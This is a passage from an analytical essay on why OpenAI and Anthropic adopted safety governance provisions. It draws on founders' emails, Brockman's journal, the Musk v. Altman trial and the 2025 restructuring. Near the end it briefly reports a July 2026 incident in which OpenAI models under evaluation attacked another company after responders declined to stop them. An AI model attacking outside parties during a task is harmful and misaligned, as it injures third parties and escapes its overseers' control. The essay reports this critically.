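On Monday 20 November, OpenAI staff published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Staff had been about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, and the press reported that the sale was in doubt without Altman. The sale was reportedly worth around $1 billion, which would have averaged $1.3 million per employee.

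A follower of Beard would find this case very attractive because a large group had a financial interest with a known date and price, and took a clear position. Beard could not establish that much for most of his delegates.

Staff numbers allow a rough check. Altman had put the staff at 375 in January 2023, so at least 395 of the 770 had joined since then. At most 70 people declined to sign, so even if all of them were newcomers, at least 325 of the 395 newcomers (82%) signed. Technology companies usually make new staff wait a year before they own any of their shares. If OpenAI did the same, several hundred of the people who signed had no shares to sell that month.

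The pending sale therefore can't be the whole explanation. A broader financial explanation is still possible, because newcomers also had jobs to keep and share awards that would be worth little if the company collapsed. But Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, which made the threat to leave much less risky.

The letter gave different reasons. The signatories complained that the directors had produced no evidence for their accusations and were not competent to oversee the company. They also objected that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever later testified that Toner had said something like this. Such a statement might have led even an employee with no shares to sign.

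Toner accepted several of these explanations. In her 2024 interview, she said that some staff were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, while others loved their team or believed in the work. She also said that people had been led to think the company would end unless Altman returned, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. Once several hundred names were on a public letter, a missing name was conspicuous, so the later signatures are weaker evidence of what the signers thought than the first ones are.

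OpenAI could settle part of this from its own records. If people with shares to sell signed sooner than colleagues hired a few months later for the same kind of work, money probably mattered. If both groups signed equally quickly, other explanations would look stronger. The order of signing would be more informative than the final total, because almost everyone eventually signed.

### Records that would allow a real test

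To find out whether ties affect safety decisions, a researcher would need many decisions on which members disagreed. Suppose that directors without ties to the founders vote for delay in 60% of disputed cases, and directors with ties do so in 30%. By the standard formula, a study would need about 42 votes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% threshold. A board of eight, half of them with ties, would cast that many votes in eleven disputed decisions. Because directors persuade one another, the study would need more votes than this.

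Eleven disputes may take a very long time to accumulate. For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach read the board minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. Boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed, and in 99% of cases management offered them a single option. At that rate, a board would have to discuss 440 issues to reach eleven disagreements.

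In the same minutes, boards asked for further information on 8% of issues and took some initiative of their own on about 8%. Requests like these are three times as common as open disagreement, and probably a better early sign of whether a safety committee is doing its job. If a committee asks for another month of testing, management may withdraw a proposed release before the committee needs to vote against it.

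The most useful record would be a list of every model that reached OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's board. It should include models approved without discussion, because researchers can't learn from delays alone what distinguishes them from approvals. For each model, it should give what the safety staff recommended, what the members asked for, how each member voted, and how long the release waited. It should also record recusals. If Bret Taylor leaves the room whenever OpenAI discusses a product that competes with Sierra, his absence should not count as agreement.

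Researchers would have to take members' ties and financial interests from records made before each vote. Otherwise they may search harder for connections among the members who voted the "wrong" way. They could also use Fracassi and Tate's method and study departures that had nothing to do with a safety dispute. Jason Matheny's departure from Anthropic's Trust, for instance, was unrelated to any known disagreement inside the company. Minutes from before and after he left could show whether the remaining trustees behaved differently.

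Some of this information may become available. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, US disclosure rules have required it to announce within four business days if a director resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and to name each year any director who attended fewer than 75% of meetings. Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect the company's board minutes, though a court can keep them confidential. This right doesn't extend to the Trust's records. The attorneys general can demand documents from the OpenAI Foundation because they supervise charities.

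Ordinary minutes would not be enough to show how each board member voted. Company lawyers usually record that a board discussed a subject and approved a resolution, and name individuals only if they dissent or abstain. A researcher would still have to reconstruct each member's position from letters, messages and other people's recollections, as McDonald did for the delegates.

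## Private papers: letters, diaries and sworn testimony

Shareholdings and votes show what people owned and did. Historians use letters and diaries to learn why they did it, and trust them most when the writer did not expect strangers to read them.

In his Commonplace essay, Woody Holton argued that Beard's most persuasive evidence was the framers' own words, which both Beard's admirers and his critics had nearly ignored. Three of Beard's chapters rely on property records and estimates of votes, but quotations fill almost half of the rest of the book. Hamilton told Washington after ratification that the ban on state laws to relieve debtors "was not one of the least recommendations" of the Constitution. Passages like this convinced Holton that the framers meant to rescue creditors and bondholders. He was less sure that they did so because they were creditors themselves, since many people with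 nothing at stake also thought that lenders would not lend again without better protection.

People may write or revise even private papers with later readers in mind. Historians know most of what the delegates said at Philadelphia from Madison's notes. In *Madison's Hand* (2015), the legal historian Mary Sarah Bilder examined the manuscript, including its watermarks, and concluded that he had revised it for years. He wrote up the last weeks of the Convention long after it ended, and replaced some sheets containing his own speeches. Bilder doesn't accuse him of forgery, but his opinions had changed and he had come to think of the notes as a record for later readers. So it matters when somebody wrote a private paper, for whom, and whether they could have altered it afterwards.

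The private papers about OpenAI's founding are harder to alter, because most are emails and texts that several people had copies of. Their weakness is that opposing parties in a lawsuit chose which passages to publicise.

### Why a nonprofit: the emails of 2015

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. Each side had to hand over relevant documents, which is how several years of the founders' messages and parts of Brockman's journal became public. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* covers the exhibits from the first days of the trial.

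These are the messages from the founding that bear most directly on motive:

| Date | Writer and reader | Content | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman to Musk | Nobody can stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first, through a nonprofit whose staff get start-up-style pay | Conviction; reassuring recruits |
| 24 June 2015 | Altman to Musk | Five people would govern the technology; staff's financial rewards would not depend on what they built | Conviction |
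| October 2015 | Altman to Musk | A Safety Board, starting with the two of them, as a "second key" for dangerous releases | Conviction; control |
| 20 November 2015 | Altman to Musk | Bylaws would require the board's consent to release technology that might endanger humanity | Conviction |
| 22 November 2015 | Brockman to Musk | The announcement should appeal to researchers and present OpenAI as neutral | Reassuring recruits |
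| 8 December 2015 | Musk to Altman | The "whole point" of the announcement is to attract talent | Reassuring recruits |
| 2 January 2016 | Sutskever to Musk, Altman and Brockman | OpenAI can share less of its science later, but sharing everything helps recruitment for now | Reassuring recruits |

Until late November, Altman was mostly suggesting ways to restrain whoever ran the laboratory. In June he thought its leader probably shouldn't sit on the governing board, though he later did both jobs himself. As the launch approached, the founders wrote more about hiring. Musk's draft presented freedom from "an obligation to generate financial returns" as an attraction and admitted that the pay was low. Conviction therefore better explains why the founders wanted a safety rule, while recruitment better explains how they worded the announcement.

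The mission alone wasn't enough to attract staff. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone a large counteroffer and proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He told Musk that he thought the staff all cared about the mission, but that a raise would be a good signal.

Altman sent his messages about safety to Musk, who was rich and already worried about AI. His October email proposed the second key and also asked Musk for money. Field quotes Musk's answer that governance was "critical" because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Perhaps Altman offered a safety board because Musk would want one. He hadn't invented the worry for Musk's benefit, since he had written on his public blog that February that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. But he could still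 have chosen a provision he sincerely believed in because it would please a donor.

It is unclear what became of Altman's proposed rule on dangerous releases. The statement of purpose in OpenAI's first certificate did not mention safety, and Field's list includes no bylaws. Still, the proposal closely resembles the power that the Safety and Security Committee has now. Altman suggested it nine years before the board gave the committee that power, when OpenAI had no products, no investors and no regulator asking questions. This is fairly good evidence that the power did not begin as a concession to officials.

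### The dispute over control in 2017

By the summer of 2017, the founders expected to need much more computing power than they had planned for. On 12 July, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that the hardware for AGI might cost a little under $10 billion. The next day Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk doubted whether a nonprofit was still the right form, and that he and Sutskever shared that doubt.

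They then had to settle who would own and control a for-profit company. On 28 August, Zilis sent Musk a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. She wrote that "*the* non-negotiable" was a firm agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. In the same message she said they wanted more shares for themselves and for employees. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company.

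Negotiations resumed anyway, and a table of proposed shareholdings from September gave Musk 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. OpenAI (2024) published an email of 13 September in which Musk told Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly and he would have a quarter of the influence once the board had sixteen members. If he meant this, his control would have been temporary, but he would largely have decided when it ended.

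On 20 September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that OpenAI's aim was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it would be foolish to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. He told Altman that he and Brockman didn't understand why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motivation.

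In the most valuable lines of the letter, the writers admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return" in two or three years' time drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their shares were good enough. No other document in the record connects a drafter's economic interest so directly to a term about power. By their own account, the prospect of money made two founders less careful for several weeks about who would control AGI. When they noticed, they were willing to risk the deal over it. Confessing a fault can be a negotiating tactic, because it makes an accusation against somebody else easier to accept, but this confession also gave Musk evidence that he has since used against them.

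Musk answered within minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

One donor had apparently given Altman a reason for this enthusiasm. On 22 September, Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Holden Karnofsky, then on OpenAI's board, was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman had mentioned $100 million, more than three times Open Philanthropy's existing grant. The report is third-hand, and Karnofsky had not promised the money. If it is accurate, it is the best evidence that the nonprofit form survived 2017 partly because it reassured a donor.

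### Brockman's journal

Brockman wrote his journal for himself, so it comes closer than anything else in the record to a document without an audience. Only extracts are public. Musk's lawyers quoted an entry of 6 November 2017 in which Brockman recorded the "conclusion" that he and Sutskever wanted a "b-corp", or public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of the same day's notes, in which Sutskever says he has only a mild preference for the b-corp and could be happy in a nonprofit. OpenAI also quoted selectively. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* points out that the company's reply did not address a more embarrassing passage about money.

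Brockman's notes of 6 November are mostly about honesty. Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. Musk's lawyers read this as evidence of a guilty conscience. OpenAI says that Brockman was giving reasons for refusing Musk's terms, and that nobody ever told Musk the two men had accepted them.

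Sixteen months later, after Musk had resigned, OpenAI created a profit-making arm. OpenAI maintains that he encouraged the others to raise billions as he left. On either reading, Brockman thought in 2017 that he owed it to a donor to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. If he had regarded the nonprofit form only as useful publicity, he would have had little reason to call its removal immoral in his own diary.

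In the passage about money, from September 2017, Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He then asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to Fortune (2026), he added that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reports that Brockman wrote this days after telling Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. That order would make what he wrote look worse. But his question about who should lead suggests he still thought a company under Musk was possible, and the talks about such a company collapsed on 20 September.

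A follower of Beard would emphasize Brockman's mention of the billion dollars, while a follower of Namier would emphasize his mention of the leader. Ignoring any later dilution, the 11.01% stake Brockman had in the proposed table would have been worth a billion dollars when the company was worth about $9.1 billion. Brockman mentioned the money and the leader together, and Musk's terms threatened both, so Brockman's refusal fits a desire for money and a desire for control equally well. It also fits the fear of an AGI dictatorship, which he and Sutskever raised with Musk that same month.

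Musk's proposal that autumn that OpenAI join Tesla, his car company, lets us separate these motives, because the more lucrative option would have given Brockman less control. OpenAI would immediately have had a budget of a billion dollars, and Brockman would presumably have received stock he could sell. He wrote on 6 November that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla", although nobody owned any part of the nonprofit. So he was not willing to give up control for money.

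He was not willing to give up money for the mission either, as far as this entry shows. He listed a b-corp "w/ appropriate control structure" first among his options and a well-funded nonprofit second. A nonprofit could also turn into a company later, as it did, whereas a division of Tesla probably couldn't. The test favors control over money as an explanation but rules out neither, and it can't distinguish someone who wanted control for himself from someone who wanted to keep it from Musk.

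Brockman also had a financial tie to Altman. According to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, emails in the case show that part of his initial pay was a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, the private firm that manages Altman's wealth. Musk learned of it only when he asked in 2017. Namier collected examples of patrons' gifts like this one. The stake did not keep Brockman quiet in the one dispute for which we have his letters. In September 2017 he joined Sutskever in telling Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, though an outsider would expect such a gift to make him loyal.

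### The 2018 Charter and the profit-making arm

By January 2018 the founders were considering an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Altman told Musk on 21 January that members of the safety team had many concerns about it, and the founders soon dropped the idea. Musk thought the offering would destroy OpenAI's credibility, and wrote on 31 January that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure" compared with Google.

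Brockman's reply that evening comes closest to explaining the promise, published ten weeks later, to stop competing with a safer rival. He told Musk, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and said that to keep it, OpenAI had to try its best to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety. He also wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world in a close race.

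If Brockman believed that, a promise to stand aside follows naturally. But he called the moral high ground a tool, and wrote that OpenAI needed to *communicate* its attitude to racing. He was also writing to a donor who had complained that other institutions' safety work was a fig leaf. The email is about equally good evidence of conviction and of a wish to reassure, as one would expect from someone who thought doing the right thing would also help him hire.

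These exchanges show no sign that the founders argued over the promise. Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April 2018 with the clause already in it, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine". The papers of Dario Amodei, the Charter's main author, would be the most useful here, but Field's list of exhibits includes nothing by him. Musk sued founders who had stayed at OpenAI, and Amodei had left by then.

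OpenAI has consistently argued that it needed a profit-making arm because, by early 2017, its founders expected to need billions of dollars a year for computing, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. Sutskever's estimate in a July 2017 email confirms that they did not invent this argument afterwards. But the need was much less urgent than the later summaries suggest. In the same email, Sutskever asked for hardware that would cost about $18 million over the next year. In his notes of 6 November, Brockman put the upper limit for 2018 at $150 million and wrote that more money wouldn't make them faster at that point. Donors might have covered sums like these, but they could hardly have covered the billions that everyone, including Musk, expected OpenAI to need later.

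OpenAI wanted investors because it needed computers, but that doesn't explain why its own executives and staff should have shares. The founders had a separate reason for that. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay. The 2019 draft announcement also listed employees' "startup-like equity" among the advantages of the new structure.

Altman didn't take any equity. In August 2018 he sent Musk the terms for investors and wrote that he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted". He added that he might want equity if it turned out that OpenAI would build something valuable but not AGI. This condition makes the statement more believable, because someone trying to look selfless would probably have left it out. It also means that he objected specifically to owning part of AGI, rather than to getting rich.

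The terms began with a warning in a purple box that investors might lose everything and should view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The company's duty to its principles and mission took precedence over any duty to make a profit. Sincere founders would write this, but so would careful lawyers, because an investor who has signed such a warning will find it hard to sue over lost profits. The warning doesn't seem to have deterred many investors. Altman told Musk in March 2019 that he had tested the structure on potential investors in the next round and they seemed to like it.

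### The witnesses and the verdict

At the trial, which opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, each side accused the other of having wanted control. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk presented himself as the defender of the original safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and pass that control to his children. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* quotes Brockman's testimony that no one person should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI". Sutskever and several former directors also gave evidence, much of it about Altman's honesty and his removal in 2023.

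Testimony like this resembles Madison's later revisions more than his original notes. The witnesses were recalling events from nine to eleven years earlier, they knew which version helped them, and some had billions of dollars at stake. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he had always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there were times when he had not. Brockman's statement about one-person control deserves more weight than most of the testimony because it matches what he and Sutskever wrote in September 2017. Altman's remark about Musk's children has weaker support because it rests on the other founders' memories of a conversation. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no single document that settled the matter.

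On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about two hours, all nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late. Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026) reports that this disposed of two claims, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which alleged that the defendants had misused money given for a charitable purpose. Musk had three years to sue, and Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jurors thought he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

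The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is a finding about what Musk knew and when. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Citing the verdict as a judgement on whether the founders wanted money therefore misreads it.

The judge's earlier rulings don't settle the question either. In March 2025 she called some of the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but refused to block OpenAI's restructuring. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her view that it was "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had existed. In January 2026 she quoted Brockman's journal when she sent the case to trial, but that ruling meant only that a reasonable jury could find for Musk. The jurors never reached the main dispute, which was whether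 the founders broke a promise to a donor. Even a verdict on that would not have shown why the founders wrote a safety clause.

### Anthropic's thinner record

Nobody has published comparable papers from Anthropic's founders. What exists is mostly interviews and legal filings, whose authors expected everyone to read them.

Dario Amodei has said in interviews that he and some colleagues at OpenAI were unusually convinced that AI models would keep improving as developers made them larger, and that size alone would not make them safe. In a 2024 podcast, he added that it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. He offered this as a statement of conviction, but it also describes how network ties determined who co-founded Anthropic, since he left with people he trusted.

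The early investors' accounts add little about why the founders wrote particular clauses. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on AI risk, led Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021. After the crisis at OpenAI in 2023, he warned that the world should not rely on such voluntary governance schemes. If he already thought so in 2021, a safety clause would have done little to persuade him to invest, which counts slightly against the view that the clauses were written to reassure investors. But he gave the warning two years after the round, and he was talking about another company.

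The S-1 contains the founders' most formal explanation of their power. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, quotes its claim that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Lawyers check such filings closely because investors can sue over misleading statements, so the S-1 is reliable about who holds which shares. But the same legal risk gives the company good reason to describe its motives blandly, and the founders would have approved the quoted claim whether they wanted to protect the mission or to stay in charge.

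Some arrangements in the filing are more informative than the reasons given for them. Once most of the co-founders have left and their special share has disappeared, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Companies once widely used staggered terms to prevent hostile takeovers, because a buyer can't replace the whole board at one meeting. Founders who cared only about their own power would have had little reason to protect the board after they left, so the arrangement is some evidence that the founders acted from conviction, unless they expect to leave friends on the board.

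The Trust, which exists to give outsiders power over the founders, has also allowed a founder to help choose candidates for the board. Because the Trust can elect most of the directors, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that the company is using the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on that committee.

Fried, who thinks that OpenAI never really chose its arrangement, told Gioino that Anthropic's founders "could have chosen whatever structure they wanted". He is right that nobody compelled Anthropic to create a Trust, but the seven founders could still have had selfish motives for creating it. Only private papers could show what alternatives they considered and why they rejected them.

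We know more about the private motives of OpenAI's founders because a rich and angry co-founder sued OpenAI, while nobody has sued Anthropic's founders over why they set up their company. It doesn't follow that Anthropic's founders had purer motives. If historians had only OpenAI's public announcement of December 2015, they would find a group of researchers who had given up financial returns for the good of humanity. They would know nothing of the 51.2%, the billion dollars or the stake in Altman's family office, nor of the "second key" or the letter in which two founders risked their shares to prevent a dictatorship. Anthropic's founders must have exchanged messages about shares, titles and control before they incorporated in 2021, as the founders of any company do. Until somebody publishes those messages, the fair comparison is between what each company has said in public, and on that evidence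 the two sets of founders look much the same.

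## Comparison: changes over time and differences between companies

Outsiders can observe what happens to safety provisions when people leave or a company receives new funding, even without the founders' private papers. If ties explain the provisions, a change in ties should come before a change in the text or in how members use it. But other things usually changed in the same months, and one of them may be the cause.

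### OpenAI takes on investors, 2019

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, staff and investors could own stakes for the first time, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The people in charge changed much less. Altman became chief executive, but he, Brockman and Sutskever had all been at OpenAI since 2015, and the five outside directors included Karnofsky and McCauley.

A simple version of Beard's theory predicts that the new owners' interests would weaken the safety provisions. But the Charter's promise to help a safer rival survived, and OpenAI added restrictions it hadn't needed as a pure nonprofit. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit managed the business, put its mission above profit, and reserved the right to govern AGI.

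OpenAI's cap on profits allowed an early investor who put in $10 million to take out $1 billion. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had decided to let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach 1,000 times in about 13 years. OpenAI then abolished the cap in its 2025 restructuring. So OpenAI loosened the limit on investors' profits as it needed more of their money, but did not change its promise to help a rival, which would cost investors nothing until a rival came close to AGI.

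The best rival explanation is the price of computers, which the founders had estimated at billions of dollars before anyone owned a share. A board of safety researchers with no stake in the company would have faced the same costs and probably needed investors too, though it might have refused to raise the cap.

### A new board, 2023 to 2024

After the crisis of November 2023, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left OpenAI's board. Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined D'Angelo, and Altman returned to the board the following March with three more outsiders. The number of directors with a job or trusteeship in effective altruism fell from two of six to none.

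OpenAI's safety rules became stronger on paper under the new board, although they should have become weaker if those directors had been keeping safety in them. In May 2024 the new board created the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as one of its four members. He left it in September, when Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies attacks on AI models, became chair. According to the memorandum signed by the California Department of Justice (2025), the committee's authority comes from a board resolution of 15 September.

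The company's staffing record looks worse. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard critics published in October 2026, counts four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. The first was Superalignment, which Sutskever had co-led. Dissolving a team doesn't necessarily end its work, and the scorecard is a campaign document. But directors create committees and managers assign staff, so the board may have strengthened formal oversight while managers cut the teams that did the safety work.

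Several other causes could explain the committee. Sutskever and Jan Leike, the other head of Superalignment, resigned in mid-May 2024, and Leike publicly accused OpenAI of neglecting safety. The board announced the committee within two weeks, which fits an effort to reassure staff and the public. By September OpenAI was also planning a restructuring that officials would have to review, and Delaware's attorney general opened her review on 9 October, 24 days after the resolution. A company about to ask for a looser structure had good reason to want a working safety committee it could point to. The committee may also reflect the new directors' experience at large companies, where boards routinely create committees.

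### Kolter's testimony

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter gave some evidence that it had when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit the following spring. Not For Private Gain quotes his testimony that there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information or data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

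This is the best public evidence about the provisions' effect, because it describes members using a safety provision against the company's commercial timetable. It also fits Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's finding that requests for information were much more common than open disagreement in Israeli board minutes. It counts against the view that only people from the effective altruism network would use such a power. When Kolter became chair, the other members were D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and none of the four had held a job or trusteeship in the movement.

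The testimony is still limited evidence, because Kolter was describing his own committee's work and OpenAI has not said which models it delayed, when, or for how long. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to matter. A formal request could be for a two-week delay to a minor model or a three-month delay to a flagship.

Both requests concerned models, and the known delays came before release. The incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 began during testing. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to an evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about this before the models attacked another company. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation.

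### The restructuring of 2025

The investors' interests are unusually clear in this episode because they wrote them into their contracts. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't convert within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese investor that led a $40 billion round the following March, disclosed that the total might fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025.

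OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, was what a follower of Beard would have expected. The business would become a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit no longer controlled. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder with a staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

OpenAI had to satisfy two attorneys general before it could recapitalize. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out that the public they represented in this case was all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, hired her own lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the deal. Rob Bonta's office in California investigated the first plan and then its replacement, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*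 (2025).

In May 2025 OpenAI's board decided that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office says the change came after "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) credited the board's own deliberation and consultation with civic leaders as well as talks with both offices. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, acknowledged that OpenAI had made several changes because of those talks. The direction of the change is hard to explain without the attorneys general, because it went against what the investors had asked for and what the executives had proposed. These accounts may still overstate the attorneys general's influence, since officials like to take credit and companies like to look cooperative.

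The final agreements contained 20 concessions. The table, based on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows the main terms under the old structure, the first plan and the final outcome.

| Term | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | For all decisions | No | For safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
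| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Required |
| Promise to help a safer rival | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Cap on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly worth $30 billion | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

The attorneys general recovered many of the terms on safety and control. Investors got rid of the cap and of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, the two terms that could have cost them most if OpenAI succeeded, and the deal closed two months before SoftBank's deadline. They also gained a way to remove directors, a power the Foundation has too. Removal by shareholders takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has a vote and the Foundation uses its 26% to object,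 about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support a removal. The investors' interests therefore explain the financial terms fairly well, but legal compulsion explains the terms on safety.

The attorneys general mostly stopped OpenAI from dropping its older commitments and made some of them enforceable. The promise to help a rival and the committee's powers were both older than the deal. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", although OpenAI had published it seven years earlier. The attorneys general also obtained new terms, including yearly public reports and annual training on directors' duties.

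OpenAI faced other pressures, including Musk's lawsuit. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes a coalition, Eyes on OpenAI, that grew to more than 60 organisations. None of them could block the deal alone, so they probably influenced it through the attorneys general.

Copying an earlier model does not explain OpenAI's final plan well. When California's nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, the state required them to transfer their charitable assets to independent foundations. OpenAI's first plan was closer to that model than its final plan, which kept the charity and the business tied together under nearly the same directors. Some of the coalition's members dislike the final plan for this reason.

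A follower of Beard would also examine the two attorneys general, who are both elected. The first term in California's memorandum keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state, which has nothing to do with safety, and the preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue. Still, it is hard to see how either attorney general would gain personally from a rule about what directors may consider when a model is dangerous.

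The deal also changed the financial interest of the body that oversees safety. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. It ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It receives those extra shares only if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years, or about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. The nonprofit's old right to profits above the cap also rewarded enormous success, but nobody had put a price on that right. Now a director who votes for delay knows roughly how much the nonprofit could lose.

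### A second director for the Foundation alone

One of the concessions dealt directly with ties between the two boards. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* lists the nine directors the Foundation had in October 2025. All of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and the attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board.

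Progress was slow. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. In early September, Not For Private Gain was still complaining that nobody had filled the second seat. Paul Christiano was appointed on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline.

This satisfies the agreement with Delaware but may not satisfy the one with California. Delaware's agreement calls for at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who don't serve on the company's board, and Christiano and Kolter plainly meet that. California's requires that "at least one *current* NFP director" besides the chair (NFP means the nonprofit) will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director at the deadline, Christiano qualifies. If it means a director in October 2025, when the parties signed, he doesn't, and one of the existing directors should have left the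 company's board.

The second reading is more sensible because the rule's apparent purpose is to have directors who owe nothing to the company's shareholders. A newcomer serves that purpose at least as well as someone who has just given up a seat. Christiano observes the company's board meetings, but the memorandum also gives Kolter the right to observe them, so the parties can't have thought that observing made someone a director.

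OpenAI Report Card says the appointment met the requirement, but calls it the bare minimum. The figures support that judgment, since the proportion of Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board fell from eight in nine (89%) to nine in eleven (82%). Under the stricter reading, with Christiano on the board as well, it would have fallen to eight in eleven.

OpenAI's three board appointments in 2026 form a small natural experiment. Two of the new directors joined both boards. The third, Christiano, joined only one, shortly before a legal deadline for someone to do so. The legal requirement is therefore the best explanation for the seat, but it doesn't explain the choice of Christiano, since a retired banker would have satisfied it equally well. The scorecard lists public relations as a suspected motive, because the Hugging Face incident had become public seven weeks before the appointment.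 The OpenAI Foundation said it wanted people who would challenge prevailing assumptions, and credited the attorneys general with strengthening its governance.

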